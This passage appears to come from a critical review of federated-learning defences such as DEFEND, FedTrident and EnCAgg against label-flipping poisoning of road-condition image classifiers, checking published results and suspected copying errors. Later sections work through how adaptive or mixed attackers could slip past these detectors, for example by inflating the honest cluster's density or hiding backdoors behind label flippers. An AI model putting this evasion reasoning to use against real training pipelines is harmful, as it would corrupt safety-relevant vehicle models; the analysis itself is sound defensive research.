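Liu and Papadimitratos also compared DEFEND with whichever older defence did best in each combination. They report average advantages of 24.99% for source recall and 15.78% for attack success rate, but the published values give smaller advantages of 18.9 and 11.3 percentage points. They also claim an advantage of 2.81% for global accuracy, but the published values put DEFEND 0.9 percentage points behind the best older defence. DEFEND's advantage in source recall and attack success rate is still large, and it did better on both measures in all nine combinations.

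### Two undefended results that look copied

The undefended values for ResNet-18 on friction (72.83%, 44.88% and 30.85%) are identical to those for DeiT-Tiny on material. Two different models on different tasks are very unlikely to match to two decimal places on all three measures.

The values probably belong to DeiT-Tiny. Source recall and attack success rate are percentages of test images, so each must correspond to a whole number of images. In the DEFEND results for friction, 52 of the 54 values for these measures are exact multiples of 0.04%, as they would be if the test set contained 2,500 images of water. An attack success rate of 30.85% would then correspond to 771.25 images, which is impossible. If the four material classes are equally large, each has 3,750 test images, and both 44.88% and 30.85% are possible.

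The drop in global accuracy also fits the material task better. Water would make up about 17% of the friction test images, so losing 27.4 points of source recall would lower global accuracy by 4.7 points, but the table lists a drop of 12.4 points. For the other two models on friction, the loss of source recall accounts for the whole drop in accuracy. The undefended result for ResNet-18 on friction is therefore effectively unknown.

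The undefended result for ResNet-18 on unevenness has a similar problem. Its three values (69.14%, 46.74% and 50.34%) are identical to those in the FLARE experiment, which had 40 clients instead of 100. With 6,000 test images per class, a single model could not produce a rate of 46.74% or 50.34%, but an average over four runs could. This suggests that the values came from the FLARE experiment.

Both errors concern models without a defence, so they affect estimates of the attack's damage but not DEFEND's own results. However, the DEFEND results appear to come from single runs, because they are multiples of 0.04%. Averages over four runs would mostly fall between those multiples, as the FLARE results do.

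### Does DEFEND match attack-free training?

Liu and Papadimitratos describe DEFEND as the first defence to perform as well under attack as without one. On average, this is true of source recall and attack success rate for the three models in their experiment. It is less true of global accuracy, which was below the attack-free value in all nine combinations. If accuracy were equal with and without an attack, the chance of all nine values being lower would be 1 in 512.

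The largest drop in global accuracy is for DeiT-Tiny on material, from 80.31% to 65.55%, but one of the published values must be wrong. The FedTrident paper repeats the 65.55% and adds a safety-weighted accuracy of 65.03% for the same model. Every error counts at least 1.36 times in the denominator of that measure, so a model with a global accuracy of 65.55% could have a safety-weighted accuracy of at most 58.3%. If the 65.03% is correct, global accuracy was at least 71.7%. Excluding DeiT-Tiny on material, DEFEND's global accuracy was on average 1.9 points below the attack-free level.

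A small loss is likely even with a perfect detector. The attack-free model learns from correct labels on all 100 clients, whereas a perfect detector would discard everything from the 30 malicious ones, including what they learned from correctly labelled images. A model trained only on the 70 honest clients would be a fairer reference because it would separate this unavoidable loss from the loss caused by detection errors, but none of the road experiments includes one.

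DEFEND's source recall was higher than without an attack in six of the nine combinations, which is harder to explain because DEFEND had less correct data. For ResNet-18 on unevenness, recall of severely uneven roads was 67.90% without an attack and 79.85% with DEFEND, while global accuracy fell from 74.65% to 73.71%. If the three classes are equally large, average recall for the other two fell from 78.0% to 70.6%. DEFEND's model was therefore not equivalent to the attack-free one.

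False positives could produce this pattern. If the server discards updates from honest clients with many images of smooth roads and few of severely uneven ones, the model becomes more likely to classify roads as severely uneven, which raises source recall. Chance could also explain the pattern, since each combination was run only once.

### DEFEND on other models

Liu and Papadimitratos tested DEFEND again in the FedTrident experiments, keeping the 100 clients and adding three models (ResNet-34, MobileNet-V3 and DenseNet-121). They reused results from the DEFEND experiments for the three original models, so only the added models provide new evidence about DEFEND.

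The next table gives source recall, followed by attack success rate, for two of the added models.

| Model and task | No attack | DEFEND | FedTrident |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V3, friction | 72.16% / 5.40% | 63.40% / 7.24% | 76.96% / 2.84% |
| MobileNet-V3, material | 83.20% / 2.93% | 67.92% / 9.76% | 85.28% / 2.21% |
| MobileNet-V3, unevenness | 71.13% / 6.90% | 61.87% / 13.67% | 77.93% / 5.33% |
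| DenseNet-121, friction | 77.96% / 5.16% | 59.52% / 10.64% | 74.68% / 6.40% |
| DenseNet-121, material | 77.09% / 4.19% | 71.76% / 11.60% | 85.04% / 2.37% |
| DenseNet-121, unevenness | 73.13% / 6.40% | 56.50% / 11.43% | 72.25% / 4.10% |

DEFEND's source recall was below the attack-free level in all six cases, by 12.3 points on average, and its attack success rate was 5.6 points higher. DEFEND still prevented most of the damage. On DenseNet-121, where undefended recall averaged 26%, it restored about 73% of the lost recall.

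Liu and Papadimitratos report that DEFEND's source recall averaged 4.75 points below the attack-free level over all 18 combinations of six models and three tasks. For the three models on which DEFEND was introduced, it was 2.6 points above that level, so for the three added models it must be about 12 points below. The claim of attack-free performance therefore does not extend beyond the original three models.

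Tuning is one possible reason for the gap. Liu and Papadimitratos chose DEFEND's rating and validation settings "empirically", and if they did so on the original nine combinations, those settings may suit other models less well. DEFEND was also only a baseline in the later experiments, and designers have less reason to adjust an older method. Running both detectors with settings chosen on separate data would show how much of the gap comes from tuning.

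### FedTrident

FedTrident had the best source recall and attack success rate of all the defences in each of the 18 combinations, according to Liu and Papadimitratos. Its averages were as follows:

| Training | Source recall | Attack success rate | Global accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 76.34% | 5.23% | 80.30% |
| Attack, FedTrident | 81.14% | 3.44% | 79.08% |

These averages support the claim that FedTrident matches the attack-free level on the two attack measures, although it fell short in some cases. On DenseNet-121, its source recall was 3.3 points below that level for friction and 0.9 points below for unevenness.

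Global accuracy was slightly lower than without an attack in all 12 combinations involving ResNet-18, EfficientNet-B1, MobileNet-V3 and DenseNet-121. As with DEFEND, the model gained recall for the attacked class and lost some accuracy on the others. FedTrident's repair step could add to this effect by overcorrecting for past poison.

### How much each component contributes

Liu and Papadimitratos also ran FedTrident with detection alone, and with detection and exclusion but no repair, for the original three models on all three tasks. The averages below, calculated from their results, include DEFEND for comparison.

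| Version | Source recall | Attack success rate | Global accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 77.2% | 5.5% | 80.2% |
| Detection only | 68.5% | 10.4% | 77.5% |
| Detection and exclusion | 79.8% | 5.8% | 78.6% |
| Full FedTrident | 84.6% | 3.1% | 79.2% |
| DEFEND | 79.8% | 5.2% | 76.9% |

With detection alone, source recall was 3 to 14 points below the attack-free level in all nine combinations. Without any defence it averaged 39.6%, so detection alone recovered about three quarters of the lost recall. Detection alone also beat the best defence older than DEFEND in eight of the nine combinations. These results are the strongest support in these experiments for using neuron-wise features, because they don't depend on excluding clients or subtracting their updates.

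Exclusion added another 11.3 points. A detector that misses some poisoned updates in every round lets the attackers keep damaging the model for as long as they participate. Once the server excludes them, the remaining rounds train the model on honest data and can undo earlier damage. The final model may therefore be good even if detection was unreliable in the first 20 or 30 rounds.

Detection and exclusion in FedTrident gave the same average source recall as DEFEND, so the angular factor and the growing penalty apparently did not improve average recall for these models. However, two of the nine recall values (79.85% and 82.99%) may be further copying errors, because they are identical to DEFEND's although the attack success rates beside them differ.

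Repair raised source recall by 4.8 points and global accuracy by 0.6 points. The experiment does not cover the added models, where FedTrident had its largest advantage over DEFEND, so it can't show whether that advantage came from better detection, faster exclusion or repair.

### More malicious clients

The undefended attack becomes much stronger as the share of malicious clients grows. For DEFEND, Liu and Papadimitratos increased this share from 20% to 50% and reported how the attack success rate changed. These are the results for EfficientNet-B1:

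| Task | No defence, lowest to highest | DEFEND, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | 10.80% to 73.04% | 3.40% to 6.92% |
| Material | 8.24% to 56.59% | 5.40% to 19.73% |
| Unevenness | 15.97% to 59.93% | 7.98% to 10.13% |

DEFEND kept the attack success rate low for friction and unevenness even when half of the clients were malicious. On the material task, the rate reached 19.73%, so the model classified about one in five gravel images as asphalt. This is far lower than the rate without a defence but about four times the attack-free rate of 4.75%. The range for material also conflicts with the main results, which give DEFEND a rate of 3.31% at the default share of 30% malicious clients.

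Liu and Papadimitratos tested FedTrident at shares from 0% to 40%. With DeiT-Tiny, they found attack success rates of 1.00% to 5.60% on friction, 0.93% to 5.68% on material and 2.33% to 7.78% on unevenness. At the highest share, the rates were between 46% and 55% with no defense and between 34% and 39% with FLARE.

In the runs with 0% malicious clients, every update that the server discards is honest, so global accuracy and recall for each class could have shown how much false positives harm the global model. But Liu and Papadimitratos plotted only the attack success rate, which can stay low, or even fall, when a detector discards honest clients that hold many images of the target class.

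Differences of about ten points in attack success rate can evidently arise by chance, even between averages of four runs. With FLARE as the defense, the rate for EfficientNet-B1 on material rose from 14.39% with 20% malicious clients to 31.02% with 30%, then fell to 21.12% with 40%, although more attackers should not make the attack less effective.

### Less uneven data and more classes

Liu and Papadimitratos varied how uneven the data was by training EfficientNet-B1 on the friction task with α values from 1 to infinity (IID data). Without a defence, source recall fell from 60.32% on IID data to 38.12% at α = 1, and the attack success rate rose from 18.52% to 32.96%. With FedTrident, source recall stayed between 78.88% and 84.40%, and the attack success rate stayed between 3.36% and 3.92%.

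FedTrident's highest source recall, 84.40%, came from the most uneven data in the test. Uneven data should make detection harder, so this result probably reflects random variation or the same bias towards the source class as in the main results. Liu and Papadimitratos call α = 1 "strongly non-IID", whereas Jebreel and colleagues call it mild. The experiment shows only that FedTrident still works on moderately uneven data for one model and one task.

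The 27-class task has 54,000 training images and 16,200 test images. Malicious clients relabelled wet mud as dry, smooth asphalt. The results for ResNet-18 were as follows:

| Training | Source recall | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 73.17% | 0.17% |
| Attack, no defence | 42.00% | 30.17% |
| Attack, FLARE | 58.83% | 19.33% |
| Attack, DEFEND | 68.50% | 9.00% |
| Attack, FedTrident | 74.83% | 0.00% |

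The attack lowered global accuracy by only 1.15 points, from 60.64% to 59.49%, because wet mud is one class among 27. Averaged over three models, FedTrident's source recall was 74.39%, compared with 75.28% without an attack. With about 600 test images of wet mud, each model's source recall has a standard error of nearly 2 points, so the difference is too small to distinguish from chance.

Liu and Papadimitratos conclude that FedTrident recognised the attacked pair despite the larger number of classes. The result makes this plausible but doesn't establish it, because they measured only the finished model. They also chose two classes that look very different and that the attack-free model almost never confuses. A pair such as wet mud and dry mud would be harder, because honest and malicious clients' updates would differ less.

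### Missing detection rates

A simulation records which clients are malicious, so the designers could have counted how many poisoned and benign updates the server flagged, how often it selected the right pair of neurons, and how many honest clients it excluded. These counts would have required no additional training runs.

Without them, different detectors can look equally good. One server might discard all six poisoned updates in each round and only one honest update. Another might miss two poisoned updates and discard five honest ones in early rounds, but exclude all 30 attackers by round 30, along with ten honest clients. Both could end with a source recall of about 80%. The second would have lost a seventh of its honest clients, perhaps the ones with rare road conditions, and the damage might not show up on a test set of mostly common conditions.

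### Random variation

None of the road experiments has confidence intervals, and the results for DEFEND appear to come from single runs. With 2,500 test images, a source recall of 75% has a standard error of only 0.9 points from the size of the test set. Results can vary much more between training runs, because each run changes how the images are divided among clients, which clients the server selects and the model's initial parameters.

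The attack-free results give some idea of how much source recall can vary between experiments even when global accuracy barely changes. For EfficientNet-B1 on unevenness, source recall was 72.31% in the FLARE experiment and 80.53% in the DEFEND experiment, while global accuracy was almost identical (74.45% and 74.48%). DeiT-Tiny shows the same pattern, with source recall of 69.86% and 78.80%. The experiments used different numbers of clients, so not all of the variation is random.

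DEFEND's average lead of 2.6 points over attack-free training is too small to interpret given variation of this size. Its lead of about 40 points over undefended training is large enough to interpret, and so is its 12-point shortfall on the added models, which appears in every case for MobileNet-V3 and DenseNet-121.

### Missing comparisons

All three road detectors take their central idea from LFighter, but Liu and Papadimitratos did not include it in any of their comparisons. They compared FLARE with FedAvg, Krum, trimmed mean, median, FoolsGold and FLAME. They added FLARE to this list when testing DEFEND, and DEFEND when testing FedTrident. LFighter would have been the most informative baseline because it clusters the same two neurons with k-means. Without it, the experiments show that neuron-wise detectors outperform general defences, but leave open whether the newer detectors outperform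 LFighter.

The comparison with general defences is also uneven, because DEFEND and FedTrident permanently exclude clients, while Krum, trimmed mean, median, FoolsGold and FLAME do not. In the component test, exclusion alone added 11.3 points of source recall, more than half of DEFEND's 18.9-point lead over the best older defence. Some of that lead might disappear if FLAME or FoolsGold also used client ratings.

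The designers also did not compare the Gaussian mixture model with k-means on the same features. They could save the updates from each round, select the same two neurons, and apply k-means, HDBSCAN and the mixture model in turn. Since the simulation records which updates are poisoned, they could count each method's errors. They could also use the saved updates to test whether FedTrident's angular factor selects the right neurons more often than the simple sum in DEFEND.

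The experiments cover a narrow range of conditions. All the road images come from one dataset, every malicious client relabels all its source-class images, and each task has one main pair of attacked classes. The attack always makes a road look safer than it is, so the experiments do not test the reverse flip from dry to water. Liu and Papadimitratos also measured the models on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer suitable for vehicles. ResNet-18 took 9.93 milliseconds per image and DenseNet-121 took 50.79, which shows that a car could run the finished classifier. They did not run federated training or the detector on a fleet of such devices.

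## Experiments and analysis with attackers who change or combine goals

In the results so far, all attackers flip the same pair of labels in every round. Attackers can also switch classes between rounds (a dynamic attack), combine goals or kinds of poisoning (a mixed attack), or plan their attack to evade a detector they know (an adaptive attack).

Liu and Papadimitratos claim that DEFEND can identify the attackers' goal even if it changes during training, but they do not test this. The FedTrident paper tests dynamic attacks. Neither paper tests mixed or adaptive attacks.

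### Changing the target class during training

In the FedTrident test, the attackers change their target once. On the friction task, malicious vehicles relabel water as "wet" for the first 10 rounds and as "dry" for the remaining 50. On the unevenness task, they relabel severely uneven roads first as slightly uneven and then as smooth. For the material task, the paper gives gravel as both the source class and the first target class, so either this is a mistake or the attack on that task starts only in round 11.

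Liu and Papadimitratos trained EfficientNet-B1 with nine methods: FedAvg, Krum, trimmed mean, median, FoolsGold, FLAME, FLARE, DEFEND and FedTrident. The table gives source recall and then attack success rate for four of these methods and for training without an attack.

| Training | Friction | Material | Unevenness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 75.68% / 3.40% | 79.25% / 4.75% | 80.53% / 8.08% |
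| Dynamic attack, no defence | 37.20% / 36.88% | 60.16% / 29.81% | 38.83% / 31.32% |
| Dynamic attack, FLARE | 64.92% / 18.20% | 72.43% / 13.33% | 52.13% / 22.70% |
| Dynamic attack, DEFEND | 69.60% / 10.16% | 75.07% / 9.04% | 63.40% / 10.57% |
| Dynamic attack, FedTrident | 78.92% / 2.92% | 84.16% / 1.47% | 81.70% / 4.73% |

FedTrident had the highest source recall and the lowest attack success rate in all three tasks. DEFEND came second each time, with source recall 12.2 points lower on average and an attack success rate 6.9 points higher.

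Because FedTrident infers the attacked pair again each round, it can replace "wet" with "dry" as soon as the updates indicate "dry". But it keeps the client ratings across rounds, so flags from the first ten rounds still count against an attacker after the switch.

The validation step adapts less well because it would compare the new water-to-dry error rate with the stored water-to-wet rate. If the stored rate were 12%, water-to-dry errors could rise from 3% to 22% in one round without a rejection.

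### Was the dynamic attack harder to stop?

Liu and Papadimitratos write that all the older defences struggle with dynamic attacks. They struggle with fixed attacks too. These are average source recalls over the three tasks, calculated from the published results for EfficientNet-B1:

| Method | Fixed attack | Dynamic attack |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg (no defence) | 42.9% | 45.4% |
| Krum | 30.5% | 30.3% |
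| Trimmed mean | 38.8% | 50.6% |
| Median | 51.1% | 54.1% |
| FoolsGold | 53.1% | 54.7% |
| FLAME | 44.9% | 57.9% |
| FLARE | 62.3% | 63.2% |
| DEFEND | 80.8% | 69.4% |
| FedTrident | 83.1% | 81.6% |

For the first seven methods, average recall was about the same or higher under the dynamic attack. Only DEFEND's average fell sharply, by 11.5 points. Like FedTrident, DEFEND infers the pair again in every round, so that alone does not explain FedTrident's success.

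The drop may have little to do with the change of target. DEFEND's fixed-attack results come from the experiments that introduced it, while its dynamic-attack results come from the later FedTrident experiments, where it was a baseline. Even under fixed attacks, DEFEND's recall on the added models in those later experiments was about 12 points below its attack-free level. Rerunning DEFEND on EfficientNet-B1 with a fixed attack and the later settings would show how much of the drop comes from the change of target.

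The schedule may even help the defender. With 20 of 100 clients selected per round, about 32% of clients take part at least three times in the first ten rounds. FedTrident excludes a client after three flags, so if it flagged every poisoned update, it could exclude about 32% of the attackers before they began relabelling water as dry. DEFEND needs four flags, so it could exclude about 12%.

The results also cover only the final model, after 50 rounds of an ordinary fixed attack. By then, later training could have removed most of the effect of the first ten rounds. Liu and Papadimitratos conclude that FedTrident accurately identifies the source and target classes in each round, but the final recall cannot confirm this. A plot of the selected neurons around round 11 would be much better evidence.

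All but one of the 18 values for friction are multiples of 0.04%, which again suggests single runs. FedTrident's recall on the material task is 84.16% under both the fixed and the dynamic attack, although the other measures differ. This could be a coincidence or another copying error.

The source class never changes, so the detector has to replace only one of its two neurons. A harder test would change both classes, switch back and forth, or begin the attack near the end. If the attack began in round 51, each malicious client would take part in only about two more rounds on average, and would probably start with the maximum rating after 50 rounds of honest updates. Even if the server flagged every poisoned update, FedTrident could exclude only about 12% of the attackers, and DEFEND about 3%. The server would therefore have to rely mainly on clustering and validation.

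### Two groups with separate pairs

The following analysis of mixed attacks is derived from the published algorithms, not from experiments. It uses the six friction classes, with 14 honest and 6 malicious clients. Some attackers relabel water as dry, and the others relabel ice as wet. As in the earlier examples, each honest client moves every output neuron by 1, and each attacker moves its source and target neurons by 2 and the others by 1. The table shows the summed magnitudes.

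| Output neuron | Four water attackers, two ice attackers | Three of each |
|---|---|---|
| Water and dry (each) | 24 | 23 |
| Ice and wet (each) | 22 | 23 |
| Fresh snow and melted snow (each) | 20 | 20 |

With four water attackers and two ice attackers, DEFEND keeps the neurons for water and dry. The ice attackers labelled their water and dry images correctly, so their updates at these two neurons resemble those of honest clients, and even perfect clustering would accept them. The server would discard the four water attackers' updates and average the remaining 16, two of which are poisoned. This would raise the ice attackers' share of the average from 10% to 12.5%.

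FedTrident's angular factor favors the same pair by a wider margin. If each attacker moves its pair in the opposite direction to everyone else, the scores are 33.6 for water and dry and 26.4 for ice and wet. The score for the larger group's pair rises more because more clients disagree about that pair.

With three attackers in each group, four neurons tie for two places, and small differences in the updates determine which two the server keeps. If it keeps a matching pair, the other group goes undetected, as before. If it keeps the water and ice neurons, both groups are visible, but the server has to fit three populations into two clusters.

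Suppose each client's update is a pair of signed numbers, the change at the water neuron followed by the change at the ice neuron. Honest clients are at (1, 1), water attackers at (−2, 1) and ice attackers at (1, −2). Putting all six attackers in one cluster gives a total squared distance to the cluster centres of 27. Separating only one group of three attackers and leaving the other with the honest clients reduces the total to about 22, so this grouping is better by the k-means criterion.

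If the clustering did put all six attackers together, the density rule could cause a worse error, which is discarding the honest updates. The rule discards the denser cluster, and attackers with two goals form a more spread-out cluster than attackers with one. In this example the honest updates are identical, so their cluster is denser. Real honest updates vary, but the server would keep them only if they varied more than the two attacks differ from each other.

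Groups of attackers that share a target are easier to detect. If three attackers relabel water as dry and three relabel ice as dry, the sum for the "dry" neuron is 26, compared with 23 each for water and ice. The server keeps "dry" and one of the source classes. All six attackers then differ from honest clients at "dry", so k-means puts them in one cluster with the same simplified numbers. The server must still correctly identify the poisoned cluster.

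Splitting into groups also weakens each attack. Six attackers with one goal can reverse an honest change to a parameter if each moves it just over 2.3 times as far as each of the 14 honest clients does. A group of three faces 17 clients that label its source class correctly, so each of its attackers must move the parameter more than 17/3, or about 5.7, times as far. If the server discards the other three attackers, this falls to 14/3, or about 4.7.

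### What client ratings could correct later

Client ratings could eventually expose the smaller group. Suppose 20 of the 100 clients flip water to dry and ten flip ice to wet, and the clustering makes no errors at the selected pair. DEFEND excludes a water attacker after four flags, which takes about 20 rounds on average. During that time, it accepts about four updates from each ice attacker, which raises that attacker's rating to the maximum of 1.

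Once most water attackers are gone, ice and wet become the most conspicuous pair, and the server starts flagging the ice attackers. It excludes a client after five consecutive flags. With about 80 clients left, each takes part every four rounds, so five flags take another 20 rounds. DEFEND would therefore exclude most ice attackers around round 40 of 60, after accepting roughly 40 of their updates.

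FedTrident would need about 15 rounds for the water attackers and 16 more for the ice attackers. It would accept about 30 poisoned updates from the ice group and could later subtract them. This repair step is more useful here than against a single group that the server flags from the start.

This correction depends on the server detecting the smaller group's pair. With ten ice attackers among 80 clients, a cohort contains 2.5 of them on average. An unattacked neuron overtakes the pair once honest clients move it more than about 14% farther than they move the pair. Moderately uneven data could cause that, and the ice attackers would then keep their high ratings.

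If the groups are equal in size and the server flags each one in about half of the rounds, then by the earlier rating calculation, a malicious client has roughly a two-thirds chance of being excluded within 12 selections. About a third of the attackers would therefore remain until the end of training.

### Untargeted poisoning and backdoors alongside label flipping

The effect of adding untargeted poisoning depends on its type. Suppose three attackers flip water to dry and three others relabel all their images at random, which moves all six neurons by 2. The sums are then 26 each for water and dry and 23 for each of the other four neurons, so the server still selects the right pair. The clients with random labels also differ from the honest ones at those two neurons, so clustering may catch both groups of attackers, although it has to handle three populations.

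A client that sends a very large random update is more disruptive. Suppose one client moves every neuron by 20 in a random direction, while five others flip water to dry. The noise adds about the same amount to every sum, so the server can still find the right pair. But the noisy update is so far from the others that k-means puts it in its own cluster. The five flipped updates end up in the same cluster as the honest ones, so the server accepts all five if it flags the single update.

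The attackers would lose the noisy client, because DEFEND would exclude it after four flags and FedTrident after three. If five of the 30 malicious clients send noise, about a third of the early cohorts contain no noisy client, so the server can flag the other attackers in those rounds. Shortening unusually long updates before clustering, as FLAME does before averaging, would reduce the problem further.

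Backdoors are harder to correct over time because their signal is weaker. If most attackers relabel "water" as "dry" and a few plant a backdoor for another pair, the server selects "water" and "dry", where the backdoor clients look honest. The backdoor clients' ratings then rise with every accepted update.

Excluding the label flippers would not necessarily expose the backdoor clients, because the backdoor signal may still be smaller than ordinary differences between honest clients. Validation would not expose them either, since it tests only clean images. Even a backdoor that used the flippers' own label pair, water to dry, could go undetected, because its updates would lie much closer to the honest cluster than to the label flippers' cluster.

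These conclusions also come from the algorithms. A direct test would mix the attack types in one simulation and report detection rates for each group, because an average over all malicious clients could hide the problem. If a server caught all 20 label flippers and none of 10 backdoor clients, its overall detection rate would still be 67%.

### Attackers who know the detector

An attacker who knows how the detector works could try to violate its assumptions about magnitude, shared direction or density, but each violation has a drawback for the attacker.

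DEFEND assumes that the attacked pair moves farthest in total. If malicious clients moved the pair no farther than honest clients do, DEFEND could not identify it from the summed magnitudes. But a minority making changes of ordinary size can slow learning without reversing it. This limit protects the model less if few honest clients have source-class images, because fewer of them counteract the malicious updates.

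Attackers who edit parameters directly could also cause the errors through the earlier layers, which neuron-wise detectors do not examine. Doing so requires more skill than relabelling images, and defences that examine the full model might detect the changes.

Clustering relies on poisoned updates resembling one another because they share a goal. The more they differ, the more of their effect cancels when the server averages them. For updates of equal length that share a common direction and otherwise vary independently, the share of each update's length that lies in that direction is the square root of the cosine of the angle between any two updates. This share is 88% at 40 degrees and 42% at 80 degrees. Poisoned updates as varied as the honest ones in the earlier LFighter example would therefore lose more than half of their effect.

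Such variety could still be worthwhile for the attackers because DEFEND and FedTrident discard the denser cluster. If the honest cluster became the denser one, the server would keep the poisoned updates and lower the ratings of honest clients. After three or four errors in a row, it could start excluding those clients. Checking cluster size as well as density would make this attack much harder, since fewer than 1% of cohorts have a malicious majority at the default rate of 30% malicious clients.

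No published result measures these effects for DEFEND or FedTrident. The closest evidence comes from *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*. In that paper, Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) built defences against their own attack, PoisonedFL, then adapted the attack to defeat them. PoisonedFL is an untargeted attack and those defences were not neuron-wise detectors of flipped labels, so the result does not show that FedTrident would fail. But it is a reason not to assume that a defence that works against ordinary label flipping will also work against attackers who know about it.

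### Angles and history as defences

FedTrident's angular factor makes evasion harder because it can reveal the attacked pair even when attackers keep their magnitudes low. If they also vary their directions to avoid forming a cluster, the disagreement at that pair may increase. The server could then find the attacked neurons more easily, even if it had more trouble separating the clients.

A client's history gives the server evidence that a single round lacks. An attacker may send honest updates most of the time to protect its rating. In DEFEND, a client's rating holds steady if the server flags 20% of its updates. If the server catches 80% of poisoned updates and never flags honest ones, the attacker can poison a quarter of its updates without being pushed towards exclusion. Over 12 selections, it can send three poisoned updates, of which 0.6 go undetected on average. An attacker that poisons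 every update gets about one through before it is excluded. Sending honest updates in between therefore gains the attacker nothing if detection is this good.

A client's history is weaker evidence when the server looks only for sudden changes in behaviour. FLDetector, an earlier defence, predicts each client's update from its past ones and flags clients that repeatedly deviate. Xie and colleagues found that it did not stop the PoisonedFL attack. On CIFAR-10, test error rose from 34.5% without an attack to 90.0%, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. A client that flips labels steadily can also pass a history check, so the server needs some evidence of what honest behaviour looks like as well.

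### Flexible clusters and trusted clients

*EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides such evidence by assuming that the server knows a few honest clients. In a fleet of cars, these could be vehicles the operator owns. The method also lets the number of clusters vary. In each round, the server does the following.

1. It compresses all updates to two dimensions with principal component analysis.
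2. It measures the distances between the trusted clients' updates and uses one of the smaller distances as the clustering radius.
3. It groups the updates with DBSCAN, a method that links points in dense regions and leaves isolated ones as outliers.
4. It uses the trusted clients to identify the honest cluster. It removes the other clusters and any members of the honest cluster that are too far from every trusted client, but keeps the outliers for a second look.
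5. A small neural network generates artificial points near the edge of the honest cluster. The server clusters again, and these points can connect honest outliers to the cluster.
6. It averages the real updates in the final honest cluster and discards everything else.

Four trusted clients have six pairwise distances. If these are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8, the default radius is the second smallest, 2. Members of the honest cluster must be within three times that radius, or 6 units, of a trusted client.

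In the experiments, malicious clients could switch between honest and poisoned updates from round to round. Zhang and colleagues call this dynamic poisoning, but it differs from changing the source or target class. They tested three model poisoning attacks and no label flipping. The table shows the range of accuracy across the three attacks for CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and 20 clients. The percentages of malicious clients are upper limits on the share attacking in a given round, since not all of them attack every time.

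| Defence | No attack | 10% malicious | 60% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 37.1–43.3% | 5.7–16.8% |
| DPFLA | 81.5% | 39.5–81.4% | 2.6–17.1% |
| FLGuardian | 81.4% | 80.0–80.4% | 9.1–16.6% |
| FLTrust | 80.6% | 53.4–80.1% | 19.0–79.4% |
| EnCAgg | 81.6% | 80.6–81.9% | 80.4–81.5% |

DPFLA and FLGuardian form two clusters and keep the larger one. FLTrust compares updates with one the server computes from its own clean data. EnCAgg was the only method that stayed near its attack-free accuracy in every case. When Zhang and colleagues raised the malicious share to 80% on MIND, a news-recommendation dataset, the AUC was 62.34%, compared with 65.17% without an attack. AUC measures how well a model ranks articles that users click above those they don't.

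The results don't isolate the benefit of a flexible number of clusters. At 10% malicious clients, FLGuardian used only two clusters and did almost as well as EnCAgg. At 60%, the larger cluster can be the malicious one, so a method that always keeps the larger cluster is likely to fail. EnCAgg can avoid this error because trusted clients identify the honest cluster, whatever its size. Without an attack, DPFLA scored almost the same as EnCAgg (81.5% against 81.6%) despite its forced split. This is some evidence that forced splits can be less harmful than the earlier examples suggest, although those examples involved very uneven data and a rule that keeps the less dense cluster.

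Zhang and colleagues also tested an attacker with full knowledge of EnCAgg and access to honest clients' updates. EnCAgg's accuracy was 97.51% with 10% malicious clients and 94.67% with 60%, where the next-best method, FLTrust, reached 76.08%. The paper does not name the dataset, but the values resemble those for MNIST, where EnCAgg scored about 98% against the ordinary attacks. If it was MNIST, the attacker's knowledge of EnCAgg lowered accuracy by about three more points at 60%. The attack was designed around EnCAgg, so the other methods' scores do not measure how well they would handle attacks designed around them.

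Trusted clients have to represent the whole fleet. If none of them drives on icy roads, EnCAgg may discard an honest update from a car in the mountains because it is too far from every trusted update. The artificial points are meant to recover honest outliers, but on MIND, removing them lowered performance by only about 0.1 points, while removing the compression to two dimensions lowered it by about 0.7 points.

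A flexible number of clusters would help detect two groups of label flippers only if the server kept the relevant neurons. DBSCAN could separate both groups from the honest clients if the server selected the water and ice neurons, but if it selected water and dry, the ice attackers would still look honest regardless of the number of clusters. EnCAgg avoids choosing neurons by using the full update, but flipped labels can be hard to detect in the full update of a large network. A detector for mixed label flipping could instead examine each output neuron separately and use trusted clients to judge which changes are normal.

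## Independent tests and evidence from deployment

All the results so far for LFighter, FLARE, DEFEND and FedTrident come from their designers, including those in which FLARE and DEFEND served as baselines. Other researchers' evaluations of related defences show some of the problems that neuron-wise detectors are likely to face on uneven data.

### Which defences other researchers tested

Zhang and colleagues benchmarked 17 existing defences and proposed none of their own, so they had little stake in which one did best. *KeTS* (Gangwal, Conti and Pauselli, 2025) and *GShield* (Sameera K. M., Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) each compared its own new defence with four older ones. None of these three studies tested LFighter, FLARE, DEFEND or FedTrident, the four neuron-wise detectors.

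| Evaluation | Defences tested | Attacks | Malicious clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 17, including Krum, median, FoolsGold, FLAME, FLTrust and DeepSight | Eight model poisoning attacks, six backdoor attacks and label flipping | 10% to 48% in a separate test of this share |
| Gangwal and colleagues | Krum, trimmed mean, median, FLTrust and KeTS | Six untargeted model poisoning attacks | 20% by default |
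| Sameera K. M. and colleagues | Krum, trimmed mean, median, FLAME and GShield | Targeted label flipping | 5% to 25% |

All three groups used a Dirichlet α of 0.5, which makes the data more uneven than the default of 1 in the road experiments.

The KeTS and GShield papers each report that their own defence did best, as do the DEFEND and FedTrident papers. The KeTS and GShield groups are also connected, because Conti, who co-designed KeTS, worked with three of GShield's designers on LFGurad, the vehicle detector that Liu and Papadimitratos criticise.

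Two defences are called FLARE, so results for "FLARE" in other comparisons need checking to see which one was tested. The older one, from 2022, targets model poisoning and was designed by different people.

### Clustering defences on uneven data

Of the 17 defences in the benchmark, DeepSight is among the closest to neuron-wise detection. It clusters clients by three features, including the magnitude of their gradients and the direction of their bias updates. Like DeepSight, FoolsGold uses the output layer, but it compares clients without clustering them.

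The next table gives the attack success rate on MNIST, averaged over label flipping and the six backdoor attacks, when clients train for several passes per round.

| Defence | What it examines | IID data | Uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90.9% | 75.7% |
| FLAME | Clusters of update directions | 6.3% | 40.3% |
| Auror | Clusters of selected parameters | 19.1% | 68.4% |
| DeepSight | Clusters based on three features | 23.5% | 54.0% |
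| SignGuard | Clusters of sign patterns | 26.0% | 43.6% |
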